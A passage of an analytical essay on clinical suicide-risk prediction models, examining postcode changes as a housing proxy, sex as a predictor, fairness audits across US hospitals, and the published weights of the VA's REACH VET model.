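Only nine of the 7,399 patients died by suicide within 90 days, too few to train a model on, so Tran and colleagues used suicide attempts instead. They identified attempts from the diagnosis codes of later emergency visits and admissions. They labelled a patient "high-risk" if a code on their high-lethality list appeared within the period, "moderate-risk" if a code on a second list did, and "low-risk" otherwise. The low-risk group therefore included people who had made an attempt of low lethality.

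Both lists contain codes for intentional self-harm, along with many other codes. The moderate list includes superficial injuries, delirium, alcohol and drug disorders, a high blood alcohol level and kleptomania. The high list includes severe injuries and exhaustion due to exposure. The researchers excluded events that the hospital had coded as accidents or assaults, which removes some of the errors but not those where nobody recorded a cause.

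A person who is sleeping rough and comes to hospital with exhaustion from exposure could count as a high-risk case without having attempted suicide. The model could then give weight to postcode changes because they predict the physical effects of homelessness. Alcohol may distort the results for men in a similar way. Men made up 64.4% of the moderate-risk group but 48.9% of the low-risk group. Alcohol abuse in the previous year was recorded for 27.1% of the moderate-risk group and 4.6% of the low-risk group.

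### What a postcode change predicts by itself

The record showed a postcode change in the past year for 46.7% of the 150 high-risk patients, 39.3% of the 247 moderate-risk patients and 33.0% of the 7,002 low-risk patients. These figures are enough to calculate how a rule that flagged everyone with a recent postcode change would have performed.

| | High-risk event within 90 days | No high-risk event | Total |
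|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode change in past year | 70 | 2,408 | 2,478 |
| No postcode change | 80 | 4,841 | 4,921 |
| Total | 150 | 7,249 | 7,399 |

The rule would flag 70 of the 150 high-risk patients, a sensitivity of 47%, and 33% of everyone else. Its PPV would be 2.8%, against a base rate of 2.0%. A clinician following it would have to see 35 patients to find one who later had a high-risk event, compared with 49 if patients were chosen at random.

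The rule's AUC would be about 0.57, close to the clinicians' 0.58. This similarity reflects the difficulty of the clinicians' task more than the value of postcodes. Some of the rule's modest predictive power must also come from other circumstances that tend to accompany a move. High-risk patients were about twice as likely as low-risk patients to be unemployed (15.3% against 7.2%) and were more often divorced or separated (18.7% against 10.8%).

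### Later studies of the same patients

Two years later, some of the same researchers explained in *An evaluation of randomized machine learning methods for redundant data* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2016) why they had included postcode changes. They classed the changes as "life events" and hypothesised that frequent ones could signify social and economic problems, but they did not test this against any direct measure of housing or income.

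The researchers compared three sets of predictors, using all 16,858 assessments of the 7,399 patients. The first set contained demographic facts, diagnosis codes and broader groups of mental health diagnoses. The second added the clinicians' checklist ratings. The third kept only the mental health groups and the checklist ratings. The researchers listed postcode changes among the demographic facts, so the third set presumably left them out.

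The table gives the 90-day prediction results as F-measures. An F-measure combines sensitivity and PPV into one number between 0 and 1, calculated as 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV). Gradient boosting adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Method | Demographics and diagnoses | Same, plus checklist | Mental health groups and checklist only |
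|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | 0.279 | 0.316 | 0.177 |
| Random forest | 0.354 | 0.325 | 0.350 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.341 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| Neural network | 0.360 | 0.379 | 0.360 |

The clinicians' overall rating scored 0.248. Going from the second set to the third cut LASSO's F-measure by almost half, lowered the neural network's very little, and slightly raised the random forest's. More flexible methods may therefore not need postcode changes, but this comparison cannot confirm that, because the third set also dropped the detailed diagnosis codes. None of the comparisons removes postcode changes alone.

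A third study of these patients used no postcodes. In *Predicting Risk of Suicide Attempt Using History of Physical Illnesses*, Karmakar, Luo and colleagues (2016) left out every mental health diagnosis and reached an AUC of 0.71 from the remaining codes, against 0.56 for clinicians. Those codes covered more than physical illness, since they included injuries and their external causes, and so a good deal of past self-harm. The researchers also divided the data by assessment, so the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data. Even so, the result suggests that most of what the Barwon models can predict comes from a patient's medical history.

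### Moving and suicide in population registers

Better evidence on whether moving predicts suicidal behaviour comes from countries that register every resident's address. Danes typically report a move within five days, according to HealthDay. It describes a study in which Ping Qin and colleagues compared 4,160 Danish children who attempted suicide between the ages of 11 and 17 each with 30 matched children. Of those who attempted suicide, 55.2% had moved more than three times, compared with 32% of the matched children.

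Children's risk of a suicide attempt rose with the number of times they had moved. Compared with children who had always lived at one address, those who had moved three to five times had about double the risk, and those who had moved more than ten times had four times the risk (figures quoted by The Society Pages). The association was similar in boys and girls. Medindia reported that the researchers could not tell whether moving was a cause of the higher risk or a by-product of other troubles.

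Roger Webb and colleagues later followed almost 1.5 million people born in Denmark into early middle age. Childhood moves again predicted suicide attempts, most strongly among those who had moved several times in one year in early or mid-adolescence. Webb told Medical Xpress (2016) that only Denmark had records complete enough for such a study. He accepted that frequent moves might be a marker of family difficulties, but HealthDay (2016) quotes him saying that the higher risks appeared "across the socioeconomic spectrum". So poverty alone does not explain the link, which weakens the hypothesis behind the Barwon predictor.

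The evidence for adults is thinner and less consistent. Damiens (2024), in *Residential mobility and suicide in Belgium*, followed 7.2 million people aged 20 to 64, of whom 4,109 died by suicide. After adjustment for age, separation, education, work and housing tenure, the suicide rate was 1.31 times as high among men who had moved as among men who had not, and 1.44 times as high for women. Damiens notes that a Dutch register study, *Longitudinal effects of physical and social neighbourhood change on suicide mortality*, found a lower risk among people who changed neighbourhood. Damiens suggests that moving is costly and unusual in Belgium, where most people buy a home early and stay in it, whereas the Dutch can more easily move to improve their situation. If that is right, the weight a model gives to a move in one country may be wrong in another.

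The reason for the move also mattered. Belgians who separated from a partner had about twice the suicide rate of settled couples whether or not they moved, while those who moved in with a new partner had no higher rate. Among people aged 20 to 39, moving was associated with a higher risk only when it followed a separation. Young adults move more than anyone else, so a predictor that counts all moves alike will raise scores most often in the age group where a move is usually the weakest sign of risk. About 44% of the Barwon patients were 35 or younger.

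Damiens had no data on mental health and could not rule out that mental illness led both to the moves and to the suicides. The study therefore cannot show that moving causes suicide, but moving can still be used as a predictor if hospitals record moves accurately and a move means much the same thing for everyone.

### What a postcode change misreads

A hospital address field is a much poorer record of moves than a population register. The Belgian study counted every registered change of residence, and the first Danish one counted every move except those along the same street. A postcode change misses any move within the postcode, which may cover a whole suburb or several small towns. An evicted tenant who finds a room half a mile away may keep the same postcode.

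Postcode changes can also miss homelessness. Song, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Change in address in electronic health records as an early marker*, examined full addresses, which are more detailed than postcodes, for 1.07 million patients of a Chicago health system. Of the 2,017 patients with a record of homelessness, 442 had no address change. Someone who loses their home may keep giving the old address or a relative's, or may stay in one shelter for a long time.

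Some records hold no usable address. *Evidence of housing instability identified by addresses, clinical notes, and diagnostic codes* (Harris, Anthony and colleagues, 2023) covered 20,556 patients in Kentucky with stimulant or opioid disorders. About 8% had only a generic address such as "Lexington, KY", and half of those patients had housing problems noted elsewhere in their records. The record system also kept only the latest address, so nobody could have used it to count moves.

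The recorded timing of a move can also be wrong. At the Chicago hospitals, staff enter an address when a patient first registers and may revise it at later visits, so the recorded date is when somebody noticed the change. A patient who seldom visits may move three times but have only one change recorded. The Barwon data may have the same problem. A third of patients had a postcode change in the 12 months before their assessment, but only 16.2% had one in the 12 months before that. People may move more as a crisis approaches, but they also visit hospitals more, and each visit is a chance to update an address. If more frequent updates explain part of the difference, the model's "postcode changes" partly measure hospital use.

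Some moves have nothing to do with unstable housing, such as when students leave for university or workers take jobs elsewhere. In Chicago, the highest average number of address changes was in River North, an expensive downtown area, while some of the most deprived districts had far fewer. Song and colleagues suggest that poorer families often stay put until something such as violence forces them out. A move to escape violence is a sign of danger, but it may also make the person safer, and in postcode data it looks the same as a move for a promotion. Among older Canadians, separation, widowhood and a sharp fall in income predicted moving, but income level did not (*Predictors of Residential Mobility among Older Canadians*).

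An address doesn't show whether the person chose to move, which may be the most important fact it leaves out. In *Forced residential mobility and social support*, a small study of Somali migrants, the odds of a psychiatric disorder were almost three times as high among people who had been forced to move as among those who had moved by choice, though the confidence interval was wide (1.1 to 7.2).

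A constructed example shows how these errors affect a model. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have unstable housing and a 6% risk of a suicide attempt, and that the other 9,000 have a risk of 1.6%. Suppose also that address changes identify unstable housing as well as they identified homelessness in Chicago, where 78% of patients with a record of homelessness had at least one change, as did 29% of everyone else. Then 3,390 patients would have a change, with an average risk of 2.6%, and 6,610 would not, with an average risk of 1.7%. Unstable housing multiplies the risk by almost four, but an address change appears to multiply it by only 1.5. The model applies this smaller increase to everyone who moved. About three quarters of them have stable homes and get a higher score than they should, while the 220 patients with unstable housing but no address change get no increase.

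### A boost for men only

In the Barwon model, the highest-ranked postcode predictor applied only to men. Tran and colleagues list the eight most important predictors of high-risk events within 90 days. The third is the interaction term "male and postcode changes" for the period 3 to 6 months before the assessment. A similar term for the last 3 months before the assessment ranks fifth in the list for moderate-risk events. Neither list includes a postcode term for women or for all patients, although the model may have included one with a smaller weight.

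The evidence for the term is weak. When the researchers refitted the model on many bootstrap samples (random resamples of the patients), LASSO kept the term in 72% of them, and its weight had a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.96. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, although the intervals for all eight leading predictors touch zero, which is unsurprising for predictors that LASSO sometimes drops. The term must also be based on very few patients. The group used to build the model had about 100 high-risk patients, about 45 of them men. If men moved as often as women, about 21 of those men had changed postcode in the past year, and perhaps five in the three months that the term covers.

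LASSO also selects unreliably between overlapping predictors. "Postcode changes" and "male and postcode changes" have the same value for every man, so which one LASSO keeps can depend on a few patients. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LASSO is "highly unstable" with redundant data and that small variations can yield conflicting sets of risk factors.

The consequences could be serious for women who moved. For example, a man and a woman with identical records might each have a predicted risk of 2.5% before the model considers a recent move. If the move adds 0.5 to the man's log-odds, near the middle of the published interval, and nothing to the woman's, his predicted risk rises to 4.1% while hers stays at 2.5%. With a threshold of 3%, the model would flag him and not her. The researchers rescaled their counts, so the true effect of one move may differ from this example.

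Leaving women out of the boost for postcode changes would be an error if moving raises their risk too. Women were about 55% of the high-risk group (82 of 150 patients). Assuming they moved as often as the men, about 38 women and 32 men had changed postcode in the past year. Evidence from elsewhere gives little support for leaving women out.

| Study | Comparison | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damiens | Suicide rate, moved against did not move | 1.31 | 1.44 |
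| Nilsson and colleagues | Suicide rate, currently homeless against never homeless | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Nilsson and colleagues | Self-harm rate, ever homeless against never homeless | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The last two rows come from a Danish register study of 5.2 million people by Nilsson, Laursen and colleagues, *Homelessness, psychiatric disorders, and risks of suicide and self-harm* (2025). The ratios are calculated within each sex, so the 8.0 does not mean that homeless women die by suicide more often than homeless men. Within ten years of first contact with a shelter, 1.3% of men and 0.9% of women had died by suicide, and 9.2% of men and 9.9% of women had harmed themselves. Some studies of adolescents have found the reverse of the Barwon pattern, with moving linked to suicide attempts in girls but not in boys (*Social Aspects of Suicidal Behavior and Prevention in Early Life*).

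In Chicago, women were 62.5% of patients with no address change and 73.3% of those with four or more, yet men had 3.4 times the odds of a record of homelessness after adjustment for other factors. An address change may therefore be a weaker sign of homelessness in women than in men, which would justify giving it less weight for women. But records of homelessness are also biased by sex. Harris and colleagues found that 64.3% of the patients whose addresses indicated homelessness were men, and noted that their area has male-only shelters. A woman sleeping on a friend's sofa would not have an address that indicates homelessness.

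Tran and colleagues report no error rates by sex or by housing status, so readers cannot tell whether the model missed more women who had moved. Checking calibration for women as a whole would not be enough, because predictions that are too low for women who moved can cancel out predictions that are too high for women who did not. A separate check on women who moved would have had very little data, since the test patients probably included about 13 high-risk women with a postcode change in the past year. With so few cases, if the measured sensitivity were 40%, the true figure could easily be 20% or 65%.

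### Measuring housing directly

Newer work tries to record the housing problem itself, and the associations are much stronger than those for moving. *Association Between Homelessness and Mental Healthcare Utilization Among People With Addictions* covers 622,614 people in Alberta, Canada, with mental health or addiction conditions. The 3,390 who met its definition of homelessness attempted suicide at about nine times the rate of the others. In a survey of American high school students, unstable housing was associated with 4.3 times the odds of reporting a suicide attempt overall and 6.1 times the odds among boys (*Housing instability types and adverse behavioral health among U.S. high school students*). This is some evidence that the effect is stronger in males, at least at that age.

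A factor strongly associated with suicide risk may not be a useful predictor. In the emergency department study *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients*, adding six psychosocial factors from clinicians' notes raised AUC from 0.645 to 0.734 at two urban hospitals and from 0.547 to 0.680 at three rural ones. Homelessness was one of these factors, but its contribution was not statistically significant once the model included chronic stress and the other factors. The estimate was positive but imprecise, so a real effect is still possible.

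The way the study measured homelessness may have hidden part of that effect. The software searched all of a patient's earlier notes and scored how strongly they indicated homelessness, but not how severe or recent it was. It found some evidence of homelessness in 30% of the urban patients. In the Danish data, current homelessness multiplied women's suicide rate by 8.0 and past homelessness by 3.4 (3.7 and 2.0 for men), so a score that mixes the two will understate the danger to people who are currently homeless.

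No single part of the record identifies every patient with unstable housing. Harris and colleagues combined three sources and found 6,011 patients with signs of it. Diagnosis codes identified 58.5% of them, clinical notes 70.1%, and addresses that matched a shelter or similar facility only 16.3%. Notes can also be misleading, since the homeless person mentioned in one was a stranger the patient had found asleep in her bathroom.

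Records of housing help are another possible source, but they are hard to interpret. *Association Between Use of Services To Address Adverse Social Determinants of Health* reports that, among American veterans with a recorded sign of housing instability, those who used homelessness services heavily had 1.14 times the odds of a documented suicide attempt compared with those who used none. Veterans in the worst trouble probably used the services most, and frequent contact makes an attempt more likely to be recorded, so the association does not show that the services caused harm. A model that used such contact as its sign of unstable housing would raise the scores of people who had found help and could overlook people who had lost their homes but had not sought help.

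## Sex as a predictor

In most countries, men are more likely than women to die by suicide but less likely to have a recorded attempt, so sex predicts the two outcomes in opposite directions. Men made up about 80% of the roughly 49,000 people who died by suicide in the United States in 2023, and their suicide rate was about four times that of women, according to federal figures cited by Josselyn and colleagues. The gap in recorded attempts can be wide among adolescents. Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, followed 130,028 patients aged 12 to 17 who had filled in a depression questionnaire at a Philadelphia children's hospital. Within a year of their last questionnaire, 433 girls and 116 boys had a recorded first attempt.

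The reversal also appears within a single group of patients. Jiang, Rosellini and colleagues (2021), in *Using machine learning to predict suicide in the 30 days after discharge*, studied 762 Danish men and 443 Danish women who died by suicide within 30 days of leaving psychiatric hospital. A companion study of the same registers counted 3,166 non-fatal attempts within 30 days of discharge, 56.5% of them by women. Relative to the number of each sex admitted, men died by suicide about 1.8 times as often as women, and women made non-fatal attempts about 1.2 times as often as men.

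### How the outcome sets the weight

If sex is the only predictor in a regression, the weight for being male is the natural logarithm of the ratio of men's odds of the outcome to women's. The table gives this weight, calculated from rates that Shortreed and colleagues published. "General medical" visits are those where a non-specialist saw a patient with a mental health diagnosis.

| Outcome within 90 days | Type of visit | Men | Women | Weight for being male |
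|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Mental health | 0.55% | 0.71% | −0.26 |
| Attempt | General medical | 0.34% | 0.33% | +0.03 |
| Death | Mental health | 0.036% | 0.015% | +0.88 |
| Death | General medical | 0.025% | 0.007% | +1.27 |

The weight given to sex will differ in a full model, because other predictors, such as an alcohol diagnosis, account for part of the difference between the sexes. How sex predicts risk also depends on the setting as well as the outcome, since women's higher attempt rate disappears at general medical visits.

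Men's suicide attempts are more often fatal than women's. Among mental health visits followed by an attempt, about 1 in 15 visits by men were also followed by a death, compared with 1 in 47 visits by women. The attempt figures also include self-harm without suicidal intent, because diagnosis codes do not distinguish it from suicide attempts. If such self-harm is more common among women, it accounts for part of their higher recorded attempt rate.

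Shortreed and colleagues count suicide deaths as attempts, but combining the two does little to correct the model's weight on sex. Only about 1 in 28 of the mental health visits followed by an attempt was followed by a death, so the model learns almost entirely from people who survived.

A constructed example shows how much the outcome matters. Suppose a health system scores equal numbers of men and women and flags the 5% with the highest predicted risk. Assume that the model is calibrated for both sexes, with an AUC of 0.82 in each, and that predicted risks follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example of separate thresholds. The men's and women's averages differ by the weight in the table for mental health visits.

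| | Model of attempts | Model of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Men flagged | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Women flagged | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Sensitivity in men | 32% | 46% |
| Sensitivity in women | 40% | 22% |

Men receive 40% of the flags from the model that predicts suicide attempts and 81% from the model that predicts suicide deaths. Each model ranks risk as well in men as in women, so the difference comes entirely from the outcome the developers chose. Each model's sensitivity was measured against its own outcome, and a model that predicts attempts may do worse when the aim is to prevent deaths.

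*Comparing Risk Prediction for Suicide Attempts and Deaths After Emergency Department Visits* (2026) tested how well a model trained on non-fatal suicide attempts predicts suicide deaths, using 872,627 American emergency visits by people with mental disorders. The model had an AUC of 0.874 for non-fatal attempts but only 0.724 for deaths, compared with 0.787 for a model trained on deaths. At the researchers' threshold, the model trained on attempts flagged 78% of the visits that preceded a death, but also about a third of all other visits.

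Male sex was one of the top predictors of death in that study, and its importance differed between the two models. Sex is therefore a plausible cause of the drop, although the researchers did not isolate how much of the drop it explained. The two models shared 11 of their top 15 predictors. The model of deaths was also trained on only 434 deaths, compared with 4,525 non-fatal attempts for the other model.

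### One weight, interactions or separate models

Developers can include sex in three ways, which a regression with one other predictor can illustrate:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × male + c × diagnosis + d × (male × diagnosis)

Here "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and "diagnosis" is 1 for patients who have, say, an alcohol-related disorder.

The simplest way to include sex is to give it a single weight, b, and set d to zero. This shifts every man's log-odds by the same amount, whatever else is in his record. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' suicide-prevention programme used a model that gave weight to being male.

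When data are scarce, a model may learn little beyond a weight for sex. *Identifying long-term and imminent suicide predictors in a general population* applied machine learning to the hospital diagnoses of 12,614 patients in Saskatoon, Canada, followed for three years on average. It identified only two predictors, male gender and older age. A model with only those two would give all men of the same age the same score.

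An interaction term lets a model weight a predictor differently for men and women. In the formula, the diagnosis adds c to a woman's log-odds and c + d to a man's. Suppose an alcohol disorder doubles a woman's odds of the outcome but quadruples a man's. A model without the interaction term must use one figure for both sexes, such as tripling, so it will underestimate risk for men with the disorder and overestimate it for women with the disorder. A calibration check by sex alone could miss these errors, as with women who moved home in the Barwon data.

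Separate models for men and women go furthest, giving every predictor its own weight in each sex. Jaimie Gradus and colleagues took this approach in a Danish register study published in 2020, which Boston University reported used the health histories of all 14,103 people who died by suicide in Denmark from 1995 through 2015 and of 265,183 other residents. Physical illness was an important predictor for men but not for women. This may partly reflect what doctors record, since a man who never discusses his mood with a doctor may have only physical diagnoses on file. The team later built separate models for suicide attempts, using 22,974 attempts and 1,458 predictors, and reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91.

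Jiang and colleagues built separate random forests for men and women instead of adding sex as a predictor. They explain that a decision tree that includes sex shows different patterns for men and women only below the branch where it divides them. A random forest for both sexes ranks predictors for everyone together, which hides differences in what matters for each sex. Their separate forests ranked alcohol-related disorders and nicotine dependence among the most important predictors for men, and bipolar disorder among the most important for women. Major depression was important for both.

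Dividing the data by sex leaves fewer deaths to learn from. Jiang and colleagues had 443 deaths among women and 422 predictors, or about one death per predictor. Their tree for men gives a suicide risk of 91% for a group of 20 men with a particular combination of diagnoses and prescriptions, and 0% for 14 men who differed only in having no recent prescription for an anti-anxiety drug. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

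Neither percentage is a patient's actual risk, because the study included every death but only a sample of other patients, and the tree gave the two groups equal weight. About 0.2% of patients would die by suicide within 30 days of discharge at the first-month rate that Jiang and colleagues quote.

Separate models may also be unnecessary where the main predictors are the same. The study that covered Saskatoon also followed 173,275 people in Norway for an average of 17 years, and mood symptoms and daily smoking raised the risk in both sexes there. Researchers could test more predictors this way with newer data from *Patterns of sex-specific and age-specific risk indicators of suicide* (Johansson, Gunnarsson and colleagues, 2025), which compared 25 risk indicators in 19,741 Swedes who died by suicide and 197,296 controls. Because the controls were matched by sex, these data can show whether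 an indicator matters more for men or for women, but not how much being male adds to the risk by itself.

A health system with separate models for men and women must still choose between flagging everyone above the same predicted risk and flagging the same percentage of each sex. *Sex-specific risk profiles for suicide among persons with substance use disorders* reports that, in Denmark, the top 5% of predicted risk contained 15% of the men who died by suicide and 24% of the women. Flagging the top 5% of each sex would satisfy demographic parity, but the models would miss a larger share of the men who die. PPV could still be higher in men, because more of them die by suicide. This would happen if the men's suicide rate were more than 1.6 times the women's.

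### Better predictions for men at Mass General Brigham

Audits differ on whether models that predict suicide attempts work better for men or women. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* tested existing models at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and found that they worked better for men.

The researchers used records of patients aged 15 to 85 seen between 2016 and 2018, in three cohorts: 1,210,222 general outpatients, 13,098 patients from psychiatric emergency departments and 7,825 psychiatric inpatients. They picked one visit at random for each patient and used Cox regression, which estimates how quickly an outcome occurs, to predict suicide attempts over the next 18 months. They compared AUC, sensitivity and PPV between groups.

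The models performed better for men in all three cohorts. Among general outpatients, they did better for White men than for White or Hispanic women on every measure. PPV was also higher for Black men than for Black women, and for Hispanic men than for Hispanic women. The researchers concluded that sex accounted for most of the differences they found between groups defined by both race and sex. They called the evidence of a disparity by sex "modest".

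### Men missed more often at UMass Memorial

Josselyn and colleagues studied 755,322 outpatient visits at UMass Memorial Health, also in Massachusetts, between October 2017 and January 2025. A suicide attempt followed 1,141 of these visits within 90 days. They built models on primary care visits or on mental health visits and tested each on both types, which made four tasks. For each task they chose the model with the highest sensitivity and flagged visits that scored above 0.5.

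In three of the four tasks, the ratios between the sexes for flagging rate and sensitivity were both below 0.70. In the fourth, a model built on primary care visits was tested on mental health visits, and the ratios were 0.99 and 0.85. This model treated the sexes more equally but predicted poorly, flagging about 15% of visits and still missing 43% of those followed by a suicide attempt.

The paper's text does not state which sex the models missed more often, but the answer for one task can be worked out from the reported numbers. The model built and tested on mental health visits flagged 91% of the 249 test visits that preceded an attempt. A sensitivity ratio below 0.70 means that the model flagged fewer than 70% of these visits for one sex, because it cannot have flagged more than 100% for the other. For the overall share to reach 91%, the other sex must account for about 70% or more of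 these visits. The researchers report that more women than men had attempts, so the model must have missed men more often.

This reasoning assumes that the researchers calculated the ratio as they define it, from sensitivities alone. The conclusion would not follow if their software used the worse of the sensitivity and false positive ratios, as some fairness tools do. In the two tasks tested on primary care visits, overall sensitivity was 44% and 35%, and the published figures do not show which sex was missed more often.

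All these results are less reliable because the researchers split the data by visit, not by patient. Even with two visits before the same attempt, one could be in the training data and the other in the test data. A model can then score well by recognising patients from its training data.

This probably helps explain why models built and tested on mental health visits reached an AUC as high as 0.98. Shortreed and colleagues, who split their cross-validation folds by person, reached at most 0.858 for the same type of visit and the same 90-day window. Splitting by visit could also distort the comparison between the sexes. Having the same patients in the training and test data improves measured performance most for those who visit often, so if women who made attempts had more visits than men who did, it would inflate measured sensitivity more for women.

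### A small gap in the largest audit

Shortreed and colleagues' test data contained 29,910 mental health visits followed by a suicide attempt, far more than the other audits had. The AUC of their best model was 0.022 higher for women than for men. The mental health network's earlier, simpler regression had a wider gap, with AUCs of 0.858 for women and 0.825 for men. The more complex model improved AUC by 0.018 for men and 0.007 for women.

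The paper's discussion states that estimated performance did not vary by demographic group. This understates the difference between men and women, whose confidence intervals do not overlap (0.839 to 0.847 for men and 0.862 to 0.867 for women in the best model). The difference is still small. In 1,000 random pairs, each containing one visit that was followed by a suicide attempt and one that was not, the best model would rank about 157 pairs wrongly if the visits were men's and 135 if they were women's.

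Tsui and colleagues reported no significant difference in their model's performance between the sexes in the Philadelphia adolescents, with an AUC of 0.79 for girls and 0.75 for boys. The model used only the 13 questionnaire answers and the severity of the depression score, with no demographic data.

The evidence that the model performs equally well for both sexes is weak, because the data are compatible with an AUC for boys anywhere from 0.10 lower to 0.02 higher than the AUC for girls. The model also gives a boy and a girl with the same answers the same score, although girls overall were almost four times as likely to have a recorded attempt. Girls may have reported more severe symptoms, which would explain some of that difference. If symptoms do not explain all of it, the model underestimates risk in girls or overestimates it in boys, and comparing AUCs would not reveal this.

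### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the number of events. The table compares the studies that published an AUC for each sex.

| Study | Outcome | Cases | AUC, men or boys | AUC, women or girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortreed and colleagues | Attempt within 90 days | 29,910 visits | 0.843 | 0.865 |
| Tsui and colleagues | Attempt within a year | 549 patients | 0.75 | 0.79 |
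| Jiang and colleagues | Death within 30 days of discharge | 1,205 patients | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The gap that Tsui and colleagues found is almost twice as large as the one in Shortreed and colleagues' data, but it is not statistically significant because only 116 boys had an attempt. The two audits found gaps in the same direction and differ mainly in how precisely they could measure them. The Danish results for deaths also show a gap in this direction, even though men die by suicide more often. This may be because men who die have fewer earlier attempts or psychiatric visits in their records, which would give a model less information for predicting their risk.

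Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the threshold, because the UMass ratios depend on one and AUC does not. In the constructed model of attempts, which ranks both sexes equally well, the ratio of flagging rates is 0.66 and the ratio of sensitivities is 0.81. A flagging ratio below 0.70 can therefore come entirely from women's higher rate of attempts. A sensitivity ratio below 0.70 is harder to explain this way, unless the difference in attempt rates was larger at UMass than in the example. The UMass models also gave extra weight to the rare visits followed by an attempt, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% risk.

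The setting and the way researchers count cases may also matter. At Mass General Brigham, each patient contributed one visit. Shortreed and colleagues counted every visit, which gives more influence to patients who come often, and women made about 64% of those visits. The Mass General Brigham models also predicted attempts over 18 months rather than 90 days, and prediction over the longer period depends more on who is at risk in general than on who is in danger soon.

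Base rates could help explain the higher PPV for men at Mass General Brigham. Most of its patients were general outpatients, and men and women had almost the same rate of attempts at the general medical visits that Shortreed and colleagues studied. If men at Mass General Brigham had a higher rate than women, their PPV would be higher even if the models ranked both sexes equally well. But base rates do not affect AUC in this way, and the advantage for men also appeared in the two psychiatric cohorts.

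These results more often show models working worse for men than for women, but the Mass General Brigham result is a large exception. A health system therefore cannot assume that its own model works better for the same sex as a published model does, even if both predict suicide attempts.

### Transgender and non-binary patients

These audits compare male with female patients, so they do not show whether the models miss transgender and non-binary patients more often than others. Shortreed and colleagues had data only on sex assigned at birth. They report that their seven health systems were starting to collect more data on gender identity and sexual orientation, which could improve predictions for patients in these groups.

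Recorded sex can be an unreliable predictor for transgender people, because models estimate its weight from records that are overwhelmingly of people who are not transgender. In a model of suicide deaths, being recorded as male raises predicted risk. A transgender man recorded as female would therefore get a higher score if his entry were changed to male, even if his health stayed the same. Nobody has shown which score would be closer to his actual risk.

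Interaction terms and separate models for men and women add further problems. In Jiang and colleagues' model for women, prescriptions that combine oestrogens and progestogens were among the most important predictors. Most of those women were probably using them for contraception or menopause, so the model's risk estimate may be wrong for a transgender woman who takes hormones as part of her transition. If her record lists her as male, the men's model probably leaves out her hormones, because the researchers dropped predictors that were rare within each sex. Non-binary patients do not fit either model.

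More detailed gender records help only if researchers keep the detail. The *Supplementary methods* of a preprint based on health records describe a gender field with eight options, including two for transgender patients and one for non-binary patients. The researchers kept "Male" and "Female" and combined the other six as "Gender Expansive". That group mixes transgender men, transgender women and non-binary people with patients who preferred not to answer. It excludes any transgender woman whose record lists her as female. Error rates for such a group could hide that a model overestimates risk for some of its members and underestimates it for others.

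Small numbers would make even well-defined groups hard to audit. The two UMass test sets contained 400 visits followed by an attempt. If transgender patients made 3% of those visits, an auditor would have 12 cases, too few to measure sensitivity precisely.

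## The US veterans' programme and the weight given to being male

The use of sex as a predictor became a public controversy in the United States in 2024 over REACH VET, a programme the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used since 2017 to find patients at high risk of suicide. The original model gave extra weight to being male and to being white. Because the VA disclosed the weights, readers can calculate how much each predictor added to a patient's score and test the arguments on both sides.

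### How the programme works

Each month, VA staff run the model on the health records of everyone who has had VA care in the past two years. The model estimates each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, explains that the programme then flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each medical facility. Because patients are ranked within their own facility, a score that leads to a flag at one may not do so at another. By 2024 the programme was flagging about 6,700 veterans a month.

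A coordinator at each facility passes the names to clinicians. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *REACH VET* (2018), the clinician reviews the patient's diagnoses and treatment, considers steps such as a safety plan or more frequent contact, and then gets in touch with the patient. In the pilots described earlier, staff did not tell patients that a model had flagged them. But Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that VA callers tell veterans they have been identified as at elevated risk.

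The flagged group is at much higher risk than other patients, but it includes very few of those who die. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of 6.3 million patients died by suicide, and the model had flagged 3.4 of them. Sensitivity was therefore 1.9%, and the positive predictive value (PPV) was 0.05%, or one death for every 1,850 patients flagged. For suicide attempts and deaths combined, sensitivity was 14.5% and PPV was 5.2%.

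### The published weights

VA researchers began with 381 predictors. In *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients*, Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) found that an elastic net regression, a relative of LASSO, had similar sensitivity with 61. They trained the model on suicide deaths, so a positive weight for being male is to be expected from the figures in the previous section.

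Slides from the VA's health care arm, the Veterans Health Administration (2017), list all 61 weights. The table shows some of them, along with how much each multiplies a patient's odds. Several predictors cover overlapping periods. For example, an attempt last month also counts as an attempt in the past 6 and 18 months, so the table gives the sum of those weights.

| Fact in the record | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
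|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric discharge in the past month | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| Suicide attempt in the past month | 1.11 | 3.0 |
| White rather than non-white | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Suicide attempt 7 to 18 months ago | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Depression diagnosis in the past year | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Male | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| Substance use disorder in the past two years | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| Divorced and male | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| Widowed and male | 0.03 | 1.0 |
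| Homelessness, or use of homelessness services | −0.12 | 0.9 |
| Currently married | −0.20 | 0.8 |

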